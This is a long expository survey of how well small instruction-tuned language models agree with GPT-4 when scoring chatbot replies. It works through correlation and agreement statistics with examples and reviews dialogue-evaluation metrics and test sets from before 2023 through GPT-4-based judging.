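# How well small instruction-tuned language models agree with GPT-4 when judging chatbot replies

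## What it means for a small model to agree with GPT-4

Automatic dialogue evaluation means scoring a chatbot's replies with a program instead of a human reader. Developers use it to compare chatbots and to check whether a change to a system improved or worsened its conversation. Since 2023 the program has often been another language model, and for a long time the usual choice was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI charged for each call to GPT-4, and the model ran on company servers, so researchers asked whether a much smaller model that anyone can download and run on a single graphics card would give the same scores.

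A small model can give "the same scores" as GPT-4 in several senses. Most studies measure agreement with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is easy to overinterpret.

### The scoring task

In this literature, a judge is a model that scores a chatbot's reply or a whole dialogue. In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) write the single-reply version as a function, f(c, r) → s, where c is the dialogue history, r is the reply being judged, and s is a score from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). This is reference-free evaluation because the judge has no reference answer to compare the reply with. Scoring one reply is called turn-level evaluation, and scoring a whole conversation is called dialogue-level evaluation.

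In one example of this judging task, a woman named Yasmine tells her wife she is anxious about work because she may not find a new job that pays as much as her current one. Her wife asks why. Yasmine replies that she may lack the skills, that her current job is secure but "doesn't pay that well", and that in this economy she may not find a new job that pays as much. GPT-4 scored this reply 2 and listed two faults: Yasmine contradicts herself about her pay, and she repeats herself.

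The reply clearly repeats itself. Whether it contradicts itself is more debatable, since a person can earn a modest salary and still fear that she won't match it. The reply is grammatical and on topic, so the score depends on whether the judge thinks its two statements about money are consistent. GPT-4's score of 2 is a judgment, and a sensible reader might have given a 3.

If a small model gives the same reply a 2, it agrees with GPT-4. If it gives a 3, it is off by one point but may still have scored the reply below better ones. If it gives a 5, it has failed to detect the problem. SODA-Eval, the dataset this example comes from, contains 122,648 replies with GPT-4's scores, so a researcher needs a way to summarise thousands of these comparisons in a single figure.

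### Why anyone wants a small judge

A language model is a very large formula, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The small models in this field have roughly 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one good graphics card. Mendonça and colleagues trained theirs further on a single card with 48 or 80 gigabytes of memory.

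After its main training, a language model only continues text, so if asked to rate the last line of a dialogue, it may well write another line instead. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples that pair an instruction with a good answer, and sometimes also on people's preferences between answers, until it does what a prompt asks. This greatly improves its judging. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, with Alpaca-7B, the same model after instruction tuning. The average correlation with the study's standard scores rose from 0.075 to 0.326 for single replies and from 0.161 to 0.525 for whole dialogues.

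Instruction tuning did not make every small model usable as a judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested Vicuna-13B, an early instruction-tuned model, as a cheaper substitute for GPT-4 in picking the better of two answers. Between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs were errors, depending on the prompt. The model often named the winner in an ordinary sentence instead of using the fixed template the program expected. Such failures can be missed in a correlation, because researchers must either assign each unreadable output a score or drop it.

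Cost is the obvious reason to use a small judge despite these problems, but the savings are smaller than one might think because GPT-4 is already cheap. Mendonça and colleagues paid OpenAI about 0.94 US cents per reply, and estimated that a human rater earning $15 an hour would cost 30 cents per reply. For all of SODA-Eval, that comes to a little over $1,000 for GPT-4 and nearly $37,000 for human raters. A small judge saves significant money when a developer wants thousands of scores after every change to a chatbot, for months.

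Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) give two further reasons in *ExpertLongBench*, a benchmark of long professional documents. Using a closed model means sending the text to somebody else's server, which is awkward for medical, legal or school records. The owner can also change the model without notice, so the same script may produce different scores a few months later.

The second worry has since come true. Mendonça and colleagues obtained their scores in March 2024 from gpt-4-1106-preview. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its record of retired models, that version shut down on March 26, 2026, and the remaining GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo versions had a shutdown date of October 23, 2026. By November they had dropped off the list of upcoming shutdowns, and OpenAI had set January 14, 2027 as the end date for GPT-4.1 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o, two successors that later studies used as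 standards. GPT-4's old scores survive, but researchers can no longer use GPT-4 to score new replies through OpenAI's ordinary service, whereas they can keep using a downloaded small model unchanged.

Small models can agree fairly well with GPT-4o on a narrower task than judging chat replies. Ruan and colleagues had judges decide, item by item, whether a piece of information in one checklist also appeared in another, and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters reached average correlations of 0.65, 0.78 and 0.80 with GPT-4o, and a majority vote of the three reached 0.82. Judges of chat replies have no checklist or reference to work from, and later sections cover how closely small models match GPT-4 on that task.

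### Two correlations and ten replies

The Pearson correlation also goes by the letter r, unfortunately, and has nothing to do with the reply r above. Write xᵢ for GPT-4's score on reply i, yᵢ for the small model's score, and x̄ and ȳ for the two averages. Then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The numerator grows when both judges score the same replies above or below their own averages. The denominator rescales the result to fall between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means the paired scores lie exactly on an upward-sloping straight line.

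The Spearman correlation, written ρ, is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores. A score's rank is its position when that judge's scores are sorted from lowest to highest. Replies with equal scores share the average of the positions they occupy, so two replies tied for places 3 and 4 both receive 3.5. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) explains that a Spearman correlation of 1 means a judge's ranking matches the reference ranking perfectly, even where the distances between scores differ.

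In an invented example, GPT-4 scores ten chatbot replies 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 2, 3. A small model scores the same replies 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 2, 4.

| Replies | GPT-4's score | Small model's score | Rank from GPT-4 | Rank from small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The judges' average scores are 4.5 and 4.2. In Pearson's formula, the numerator is 7.0 and the denominator is √(10.5 × 7.6), about 8.93, so r = 0.78. Using ranks instead of scores, the numerator is 31.5 and the denominator is √(40.5 × 67.5), about 52.3, so ρ = 0.60. The judges gave the same score to five of the ten replies. A paper could honestly report 0.78, 0.60 or 50% for this small model, and readers would form rather different opinions of it.

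Both judges scored reply 9 a 2, and this reply contributes 5.5 of the 7.0 in the numerator of Pearson's r. Without it, r falls from 0.78 to 0.32. Spearman's correlation also falls to 0.32. The two coefficients are equal because each judge's remaining scores take only two values, and ranking two values only relabels them. The small model's other scores are unchanged, so both drops come from removing the one bad reply on which it and GPT-4 agreed.

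This matters in practice because real scores aren't spread evenly from 1 to 5. In SODA-Eval, where the scores are distributed much like those in the invented list, GPT-4 gave 80.69% of the replies the top score, 8.35% a 2, and roughly 5% each a 3 and a 4. With scores this skewed, a minority of flawed replies accounts for most of the variation, so a correlation largely measures whether the small model caught them. In a test set of thousands, no single reply affects the correlation as much as reply 9 does, but the mix of replies still matters a great deal, and the same judge can look better on a set with more bad replies.

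*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* recommends Spearman correlation over Pearson because it is more robust to outliers. That is true for an occasional extreme value on a fine-grained scale, but Spearman offers limited protection on a five-point scale with many 5s, as the drop from 0.60 to 0.32 shows.

Many textbooks give a shortcut for Spearman's correlation, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a reply's two ranks and n is the number of replies. The shortcut is correct only when there are no tied scores. On the ten replies, which include ties, it gives 0.73 instead of 0.60.

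Judges that produce fractions instead of whole numbers are at a disadvantage under Spearman's ρ when GPT-4's scores contain many ties. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, asked their open models a yes-or-no question about the reply and used the probability of "Yes", divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", as the score. Such scores almost never tie. GPT-4 gave eight of the ten replies a 5, so a judge with ten distinct scores must put those eight in some order, which lowers ρ. Even if the judge never reverses a pair that GPT-4 ranked, its ρ on the ten replies cannot exceed 0.70. With SODA-Eval's score distribution, the ceiling is about 0.69. A judge that answers in whole numbers can still reach 1, so comparing the two kinds of judge by Spearman alone is not quite fair.

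### Exact agreement

Suppose another small model always scores one point below GPT-4, giving the ten replies 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, 2. Subtracting a constant shifts every score and the average equally, so both correlations equal 1 even though the two judges never give the same score. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, notes that a grader whose strictness differs from that of humans by a constant amount can have a high r even when its scores are far from theirs. It therefore also reports the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between the two scores in points.

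Whether the offset matters depends on how the scores are used. A harsh judge can still show a developer which of two chatbots is better, provided it is equally harsh to both. But the offset matters if the developer discards every reply scored below 3, because a harsh judge may reject replies that GPT-4 would keep.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures exact agreement and subtracts what luck would produce:

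κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of replies that get the same score from both judges. Pₑ is the share expected to match if each judge kept its own mix of scores but assigned them at random. On the ten replies, Pₒ is 0.5. GPT-4 gives a 5 to eight of them and the small model gives a 5 to four, so both would give a 5 by chance 32% of the time and a 2 another 1%, which makes Pₑ 0.33. Kappa is therefore (0.5 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.25.

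| Comparison with GPT-4 | r | ρ | Identical scores | κ | Mean gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, ten replies | 0.78 | 0.60 | 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Same model, without reply 9 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 4 of 9 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Judge always one point lower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 of 10 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

Correcting for chance agreement matters when ratings are skewed. A judge that gave every reply in SODA-Eval a 5 would match GPT-4 more than 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0 and its correlation would be undefined because its scores never vary. Real studies show a smaller gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the best models gave the same rating as people 79% of the time, but kappa between people and models was only 0.34 to 0.44. Spearman correlations were higher, from 0.50 to 0.62.

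On a five-point scale, plain kappa has the weakness of counting a 4 against a 5 as a complete miss, the same as a 1 against a 5. A common variant weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On the ten replies, weighted kappa is 0.74, while plain kappa is 0.25. Even for the judge that is always one point low, weighted kappa is 0.68. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states the weighting.

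*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with three human raters on 1,994 answers to factual questions. It gives the example of an imaginary judge that is always 0.3 points too harsh on a scale from 0 to 1, and so has a high correlation with people (r = 0.95) but a kappa of only 0.45. Of the 36 real models that reached a correlation of 0.80 with people, 27 also passed a test of exact agreement based on kappa, while the other quarter failed. The two measures largely agreed on which models were best, since the top four on the kappa test ranked first, second, third and fifth by correlation.

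### Uncertainty and noise

A correlation from a sample is an estimate, and the standard way to put a 95% confidence interval around it is Fisher's method. *A parametric bootstrap approach for computing confidence intervals for genetic correlations* describes the method for use in genetics, and it applies directly here. The method converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), whose sampling error is approximately normal. It then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, each equal to 1/√(n − 3) for a sample of size n, and converts both ends back to correlations.

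For the ten replies, r = 0.78 becomes z = 1.05 with a standard error of 0.38, which gives a 95% interval for r from 0.30 to 0.95. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* uses a slightly larger standard error, √((1 + r²/2)/(n − 3)), for rank-type measures such as Spearman's ρ. With it, the interval around ρ = 0.60 runs from −0.11 to 0.91. Because that interval includes zero, ten replies are too few to establish that the two judges rank replies in a similar order.

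Correlations are less precise when they come from smaller samples. Mendonça and colleagues kept 12,237 replies for testing, and at that size a correlation of 0.30 has an interval from 0.28 to 0.32. They checked GPT-4 against people on 100 replies, and the Spearman correlation was 0.73, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.82.

These margins are probably too narrow. The method assumes that both sets of scores follow a bell curve, but the scores are bunched at 5. It also assumes that observations are independent, but the 12,237 test replies come from only about a thousand conversations, and replies in the same conversation share speakers, a topic and often faults.

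Noise in a judge is a separate matter, because it doesn't average out in a larger sample. Ask GPT-4 to score the same reply twice and it may give 4 and then 5. This randomness lowers any correlation with GPT-4, however good the other judge is. The psychologist Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, worked out the size of the effect, which statisticians call attenuation. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, gives the correction:

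true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of judge 1 × reliability of judge 2)

Reliability here is the correlation between a judge's scores and the scores it would give if it judged the same replies again. In one of Moss's examples, scores on a self-esteem questionnaire and a perseverance questionnaire correlate at 0.38, and the questionnaires' reliabilities are 0.75 and 0.68. The square root of the product of the reliabilities is 0.71, so the corrected correlation is 0.38/0.71, or 0.53.

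Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 score each item five times and found that any two rounds generally correlated above 0.65 on average. We can use 0.65 as a rough estimate of the reliability of a single round. Even if a small model had no randomness of its own and perfectly matched GPT-4's average score over many rounds, its correlation with a single round would then be only √0.65, or about 0.81. Averaging five rounds, as Zhang and colleagues did, raises the reliability to about 0.90 and the highest possible correlation to 0.95. SODA-Eval has one GPT-4 score per reply, but Mendonça and colleagues used a setting that makes GPT-4 vary less from run to run, so the highest possible correlation there may well be above 0.81, though still below 1.

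The correction has limits. Another pair of questionnaires in Moss's paper correlates at 0.57 with reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55, and the formula returns 1.03, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. Moss shows that the usual interval around a corrected correlation is often too narrow because it ignores error in the reliabilities, and advises researchers to look for scores that do not pile up at either end of the scale. SODA-Eval's scores do pile up this way. The formula also assumes that the two judges err independently. If both overrate long replies, that shared bias raises the observed correlation, and correcting for noise does not remove the increase.

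### Agreement with whom

A study of small models as judges can compare a small model with GPT-4, GPT-4 with people, or a small model with people. Meta-evaluation, the testing of judges, usually means comparing their scores with human scores. A study must compare a small model with GPT-4 to find out whether it can replace GPT-4, but must also compare it with people to find out whether it judges well.

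It is tempting to chain the results: the small model agrees with GPT-4, GPT-4 agrees with people, so the small model agrees with people. Correlations do not chain like that. If the small model correlates with GPT-4 at a and GPT-4 correlates with people at b, all on the same replies, then the correlation between the small model and people can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a = 0.6 and b = 0.7, which would be respectable figures in this field, the small model's correlation with people could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99, so it might agree with them almost perfectly or not at all. Even if both a and b were 0.9, the correlation could be as low as 0.62.

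Chaining comparisons is even less reliable when each uses different replies. Mendonça and colleagues compared small models with GPT-4 on the 12,237 test replies, and GPT-4 with five human raters on 100 replies. To compare small models with people, they used two older collections, FED and DSTC10, whose replies mostly come from an earlier generation of chatbots.

Some published averages combine agreement with GPT-4 and agreement with people. Zhang and colleagues used twelve datasets in which people had scored only some of the qualities, and they had GPT-4 supply the missing scores. Only one of the six dialogue-level datasets, with 125 dialogues, came with human scores for the qualities under study. The averages for whole dialogues, including Alpaca's 0.525 above, therefore mostly measure agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

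*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) also mixes different measures, reporting a single median of 0.69 for ten Pearson and three Spearman correlations between model judges and medical experts. The ten invented replies gave 0.78 by one of these measures and 0.60 by the other, so a difference that large between two studies may come only from the choice of formula.

Disagreement with GPT-4 does not necessarily mean the small model is wrong, either. In the test by Han and colleagues, judges compared answers with a known correct answer. The judgments of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, correlated with human judgments at 0.818, compared with 0.811 for GPT-4.

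## Before 2023: why chatbot replies are hard to score

Programs that score text existed long before GPT-4, and some worked fairly well for machine translation. When researchers applied them to chatbots, the scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings of the replies. A translation has to keep the meaning of the original, but a chat message can have many sensible replies with different meanings.

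One dialogue history can have many good replies, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017), the paper they usually cite for it, traces the variety to facts missing from the history, such as a speaker's hobby. A climber and a chess player will answer a friend's question about weekend plans differently. Both answers will be fine, and they may not share a single word.

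### Counting shared words

BLEU, the best known of the older measures, dates from 2002. It compares a reply with a reference, which in dialogue is usually the answer a person actually gave, and counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the two share. For each n, the precision Pₙ is the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The score is

BLEU-N = b · exp((1/N) · Σ ln Pₙ), with n running from 1 to N

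where b is a penalty for replies shorter than the reference. The exponential part is a geometric mean, so if any one precision is zero, the whole score is zero. Most papers set N to 4.

In an invented exchange, a user writes, "My sister is visiting this weekend. Any idea where we could eat?" The reference reply is "You should try the new Thai place on Mill Street." One chatbot replies, "Does she like seafood? The Harbour Grill is lovely." Another replies, "You should try the new phone on sale."

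| Reply | Words found in the reference | Word pairs found in the reference | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Grill | 1 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Phone on sale | 6 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The good reply gets its 0.10 for the word "the". The useless one does well because it opens like the reference.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives a harder example. One friend suggests seeing a film, the reference reply declines, and the chatbot accepts with enthusiasm. Both replies are reasonable, but the chatbot's scores 0 when its words are compared with the reference's. A program that compared meanings instead would have the same trouble, because the two replies mean opposite things.

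To find out how much this matters, Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers from a computer science department to rate replies from 1 to 5. The researchers used 20 dialogue histories from Twitter and 20 from a technical support forum for the Ubuntu operating system. Each history came with five replies: a random line from elsewhere in the data, one from each of three chatbots, and one written by a person. The researchers dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with the others'.

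On Twitter, BLEU-2 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.36. METEOR, which also matches synonyms and word stems, reached 0.19, and ROUGE, a measure from text summarisation, reached 0.12. Three measures based on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words lie close together, reached 0.21 to 0.23. On Ubuntu, no measure's correlation differed reliably from zero. When the researchers split the volunteers at random into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at about 0.95.

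With 100 replies per source, the 95% interval around 0.36 runs from about 0.17 to 0.52, so the estimate is imprecise. But the test was easy, because a fifth of the replies were random lines, which any useful measure should score low.

Much of BLEU-2's 0.36 correlation with human scores came from punctuation and common function words, which carry little meaning. When the researchers removed them, the correlation fell to 0.20. BLEU-4, the usual choice, gave only four replies a score above one billionth. It still correlated at 0.34 because the software adds a tiny constant to avoid zeros, which lets shared words and word pairs slightly affect the score. BLEU-1 was also sensitive to length. It averaged 0.10 when a reply and its reference differed in length by six words or more, and 0.17 otherwise, while the human scores were nearly the same.

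One remedy is to collect more references. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) did this for DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, and the measures' scores then correlated better with people's judgments. Most measures had ranked human replies below chatbot replies when given one reference, but consistently ranked them higher when given several. Still, nobody can write down every good reply to an open-ended question.

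Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, trained a neural network, ADEM, to predict human scores. It beat BLEU by a wide margin on their data. Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, tested it with altered replies and found that reversing the word order could distort its scores. ADEM still needed a reference reply, and it also needed human scores for training.

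### Scoring without a reference

The next measures looked only at the dialogue history and the reply. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, built theirs on RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained it on self-supervised tasks, in which the right answers come from the text itself and nobody has to rate anything. USR works in three steps:

1. It hides each word of the reply in turn, asks RoBERTa how probable the hidden word is given everything around it, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. An ungrammatical or odd reply contains many improbable words. This score stands for how understandable and natural the reply is.
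2. A second version of the model has learned to tell the true next line of a conversation from a line picked at random. Its estimated probability that the reply is the true one stands for how well the reply fits the history, how interesting it is and whether it uses the background fact that the chatbot received.
3. A regression, which is a weighted sum, combines the five scores into one for overall quality.

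The second step is a plausible measure of interest because a bland line such as "That's true, I agree" appears in training both as a true reply and as a random one, so the model should learn to give it a probability near one half. A reply that fits only this conversation should get a higher probability.

The third step does use human ratings, because Mehri and Eskenazi took the weights from a regression that predicts people's overall scores from their scores on the five qualities. USR, short for "UnSupervised and Reference free", is therefore not fully unsupervised.

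On replies to conversations from Topical-Chat, in which two people discuss interesting facts, USR correlated with people's overall scores at 0.42 by both coefficients. METEOR, the best of the word-overlap measures, reached 0.34 by one and 0.39 by the other. On PersonaChat, where the speakers play characters with short biographies, USR's combined score reached 0.47 by one coefficient and 0.41 by the other. The paper's main table and appendix label these two columns in opposite order, so it is unclear which is which, though a later rerun by other researchers suggests that the Spearman figure is the lower one. The 0.48 in the paper's abstract is for the second step alone.

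USR also ranked whole chatbots in the same order that people did, a Spearman correlation of 1.0. But it ranked only five sources of replies on Topical-Chat and four on PersonaChat, and one source in each set was a human writer.

In the same year, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, proposed FED, short for fine-grained evaluation of dialog. DialoGPT is a chatbot that its makers trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit. FED puts DialoGPT in the user's place and calculates how likely it is to answer a reply with certain fixed remarks, such as "Wow! Very interesting." or "That's really boring". For a history c and a reply r, the score for one quality is

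Σ D(c + r, pᵢ) − Σ D(c + r, nᵢ)

where the pᵢ are positive remarks, the nᵢ are negative ones, and D is the logarithm of the probability that DialoGPT would produce that remark next. Suppose D is −14 for the praise and −17 for the complaint. The score is then 3, which means that DialoGPT is e³, or about 20, times likelier to praise the reply than to call it boring. To score a whole conversation, FED leaves out r and asks what DialoGPT would say at the end.

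Mehri and Eskenazi wrote up to four positive and four negative remarks for each of 18 qualities and adjusted them slightly using ten conversations. For some qualities they wrote only negative remarks, because a user might object to an irrelevant reply, for example, but would rarely praise a reply for being relevant.

The largest DialoGPT model tested has 762 million parameters, within the range of today's small models, but it isn't instruction-tuned, so nobody could simply ask it for a score. Its overall scores correlated with people's at 0.21 for single replies and 0.44 for whole conversations. It did best on qualities that Reddit users tend to comment on, with correlations of 0.41 for whether a reply was interesting and 0.48 for whether a conversation went into depth. The correlations were only 0.11 for whether a reply was understandable and 0.12 for whether a chatbot stayed consistent,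 a quality that few people comment on in a forum with many participants.

### The same measures on other data

The inventors of a measure usually tested it on data that they had collected themselves. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, ran 23 measures on 10 datasets. Two of the three had invented USR and FED, so they had little reason to make those two look bad. The Spearman correlations with human scores varied enormously:

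| Measure | Topical-Chat replies (USR data) | ConvAI2 replies (GRADE data) | DailyDialog replies (GRADE data) | FED replies | FED conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.01 | no reference | no reference |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| GRADE | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| DynaEval | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| FED | −0.14 | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

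GRADE tracks how topics change from one line to the next, and DynaEval assesses the coherence of the whole conversation. Most measures did best on the data their inventors first tested them on. FED was a partial exception, reaching only 0.10 on its own replies, half the figure its inventors had reported. The original paper reports 0.09 to 0.12 for other versions of DialoGPT, so the choice of version may explain the gap. ADEM, despite promising early results, scored −0.06 on Topical-Chat.

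Yeh and colleagues offer several reasons. A measure trained on one kind of conversation tends to do worse on another. Many measures were also trained on short exchanges, and most measures built on BERT, a relative of RoBERTa, got worse as conversation histories grew longer. The histories average 23 words in ConvAI2 and 87 in FED.

Replies from better chatbots are also harder to score. A weak chatbot produces replies full of irrelevant words, which even METEOR can detect. When every reply is fluent and roughly on topic, scoring them means judging which one suits the conversation, which is much harder. Later judges had this harder task because the chatbots they scored were better.

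*Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition held as part of the tenth Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC10). Nine teams tuned their measures on 14 public datasets, including FED and USR, and then submitted scores for five hidden ones. The rules forbade training directly on human scores. The winning team combined seven measures and reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.30, against 0.18 for the organisers' baseline. The team with by far the best average on the public data, 0.52, fell to 0.02 on the hidden data. The organisers don't explain the drop, but the team's measure seems to have been fitted too closely to the public data.

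At the end of 2021, the state of the art was a correlation of about 0.30 on unfamiliar data. Five years earlier, Liu and colleagues had raised the possibility that learning to score replies might be no easier than learning to write them. If so, good automatic judges would not be possible until there were good chatbots, and that is roughly what happened.

### What stays hard without a reference

Dropping the reference solves the one-to-many problem but doesn't settle what makes a reply good. FED's raters scored eight qualities of each reply and ten of each conversation, as well as their overall impression. Mehri and Eskenazi estimated how much each quality contributed to that impression. For single replies, the largest contributors were relevance at 18%, interest at 16% and fluency at 14%, so no quality dominated. Raters of the USR data also weighed the qualities differently. One cared most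 about natural wording, while another paid more attention to whether the reply used the background fact.

Scores for single replies can favour a chatbot that people would enjoy talking to less. In FED, single replies by Google's chatbot Meena got an average overall score of 4.19, compared with 3.85 for replies by people. For whole conversations, Meena averaged 4.11 and people 4.60. A plain "Oh, why?", for example, scores low as a reply but may keep a conversation going.

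People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them. For FED, five crowdworkers rated each item, and the reported agreement is the Spearman correlation between one rater's scores and the raters' average. For single replies, it was 0.82 for the overall impression and above 0.7 for six of the eight specific qualities, including interest (0.82) and relevance (0.75). The other two were semantic appropriateness (0.68) and understandability (0.52). For whole conversations, consistency was the outlier at 0.56.

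Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that understandability and consistency scored lower because raters could answer only yes or no, with no "somewhat" option. Lack of variation probably also contributed, since about 96% of the understandability answers were yes.

The higher figures are inflated because the researchers first discarded some of the scores. Each item had five scores, and they removed the one furthest from the average if it was more than half a standard deviation away. The furthest score is always that far away unless all five are identical, so the rule removed a score whenever the raters disagreed at all.

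Raters agreed less on other datasets. Three dialogue researchers scored each reply in the USR data, after a practice round and a discussion of the instructions. The average correlation between two of them was 0.72 for overall quality on Topical-Chat and 0.66 on PersonaChat, but only 0.49 and 0.48 for naturalness. For the three GRADE datasets, which crowdworkers rated, Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues put the agreement between 0.38 and 0.45. The 0.45 was for ConvAI2, where the GRADE metric's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the human ratings. This doesn't show that GRADE judges better than a person, because its scores were compared with the average of eight to ten raters, which is less noisy than one rater's scores.

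Better instructions can reduce disagreement between annotators but not eliminate it. For *MEDAL* (2025), a later benchmark of chatbot conversations in several languages, annotators marked whether a chatbot showed particular faults, and they agreed in more than 89% of cases on average. Agreement was above 95% for unsafe or factually wrong replies, but for repetition it could drop to about 74%. Several annotators later attributed their disagreements to personal opinion. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) gives the inconsistency of human evaluation as a reason to develop automatic measures. However, researchers then have to test those measures against human judgments that are themselves inconsistent.

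Contradictions are hard to score for a different reason. People can usually agree on a clear one once they see it, but it may not be visible in the reply alone. A chatbot's claim that it has never owned a pet looks fine unless the reader knows that it described its dog ten lines earlier. *CDConv* (2022) reports an inspection of 200 conversations between people and two Chinese chatbots, which averaged about 30 turns and roughly one contradiction each. In 54% of these contradictions, the chatbot contradicted something earlier in the conversation. In the rest, it contradicted itself within a single reply or mixed up who was speaking. A judge that reads only the last line or two will miss many of the contradictions that depend on earlier turns, but contradictions are so rare that this may barely lower its correlation with human scores.

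*I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020) describes a program that pairs the new line with each earlier line and uses a language model to judge whether the two contradict each other. This worked better on unfamiliar kinds of dialogue than giving the model the whole conversation as one block of text. However, it requires one check per earlier line and can miss a contradiction that emerges only from three lines taken together.

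### The test sets that later studies reuse

The human ratings have outlived most of the measures they came with. Three collections recur in the studies of language models as judges:

| Test set | What people rated | Where the replies came from | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| FED | 124 conversations, and three replies from each | Meena, Mitsuku and people | 5 |
| USR, Topical-Chat part | 360 replies | One small Transformer model with four settings, and people | 3 |
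| USR, PersonaChat part | 300 replies | Two LSTM models, a memory network and people | 3 |
| DSTC10, new part | 9,500 replies | Eight chatbots, from LSTM models to GPT-3, plus people and random lines | 4 |

Mitsuku is a chatbot that works largely from handwritten rules. LSTMs and memory networks are kinds of neural network that researchers used before the Transformer, the design behind current language models, became standard. The eight chatbots in DSTC10 cover the widest range. Four are LSTM-era systems, and the others are BlenderBot, DialoGPT, T5 and GPT-3. After filtering, the DSTC10 raters reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

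Some papers use "DSTC10" to mean these 9,500 replies, and others use it to mean all five hidden datasets or the public collection, which already includes FED and USR. Two studies that report results "on DSTC10" may therefore have few replies in common.

Zhang and colleagues used both parts of USR and all of FED in their 2023 comparison of judges. FED was the only one of their datasets that needed no scores from GPT-4. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) lists several other studies that rely on the same collections, and argues that the chatbots in those collections are too weak to test a modern judge.

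## 2023: prompted language models become judges and GPT-4 the standard

By early 2023, ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in late 2022, and several less famous models could usually follow requests in ordinary English. Researchers no longer had to train a network for each quality they wanted to measure, as they had for USR, because they could describe the quality in a prompt. Getting a usable number back was harder, and within a few months researchers had tried four ways of doing it.

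### Getting a number out of a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In ordinary chat the software picks one token and discards the probabilities, but a researcher can use them to compute a score.

Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, scored a text by how likely a model would be to write it. They assumed that a model with instructions to write, say, a relevant reply gives relevant replies a higher probability than irrelevant ones. For a reply with tokens h₁ to hₘ, the score is

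GPTScore = Σ wₜ · log p(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, T), with t running from 1 to m

where T is a prompt that holds the task, a definition of the quality and the dialogue history, and wₜ is the weight of each token. Fu and colleagues weighted all tokens equally. Suppose a reply has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and every weight is 1. The score is ln(0.01), or −4.6. Adding a fourth token with probability 0.5 lowers it to −5.3, so a plain sum penalises long replies unless the weights correct for length. Likelihood also favours the predictable. "That sounds nice" is a likelier reply to almost anything than the name of a good restaurant.

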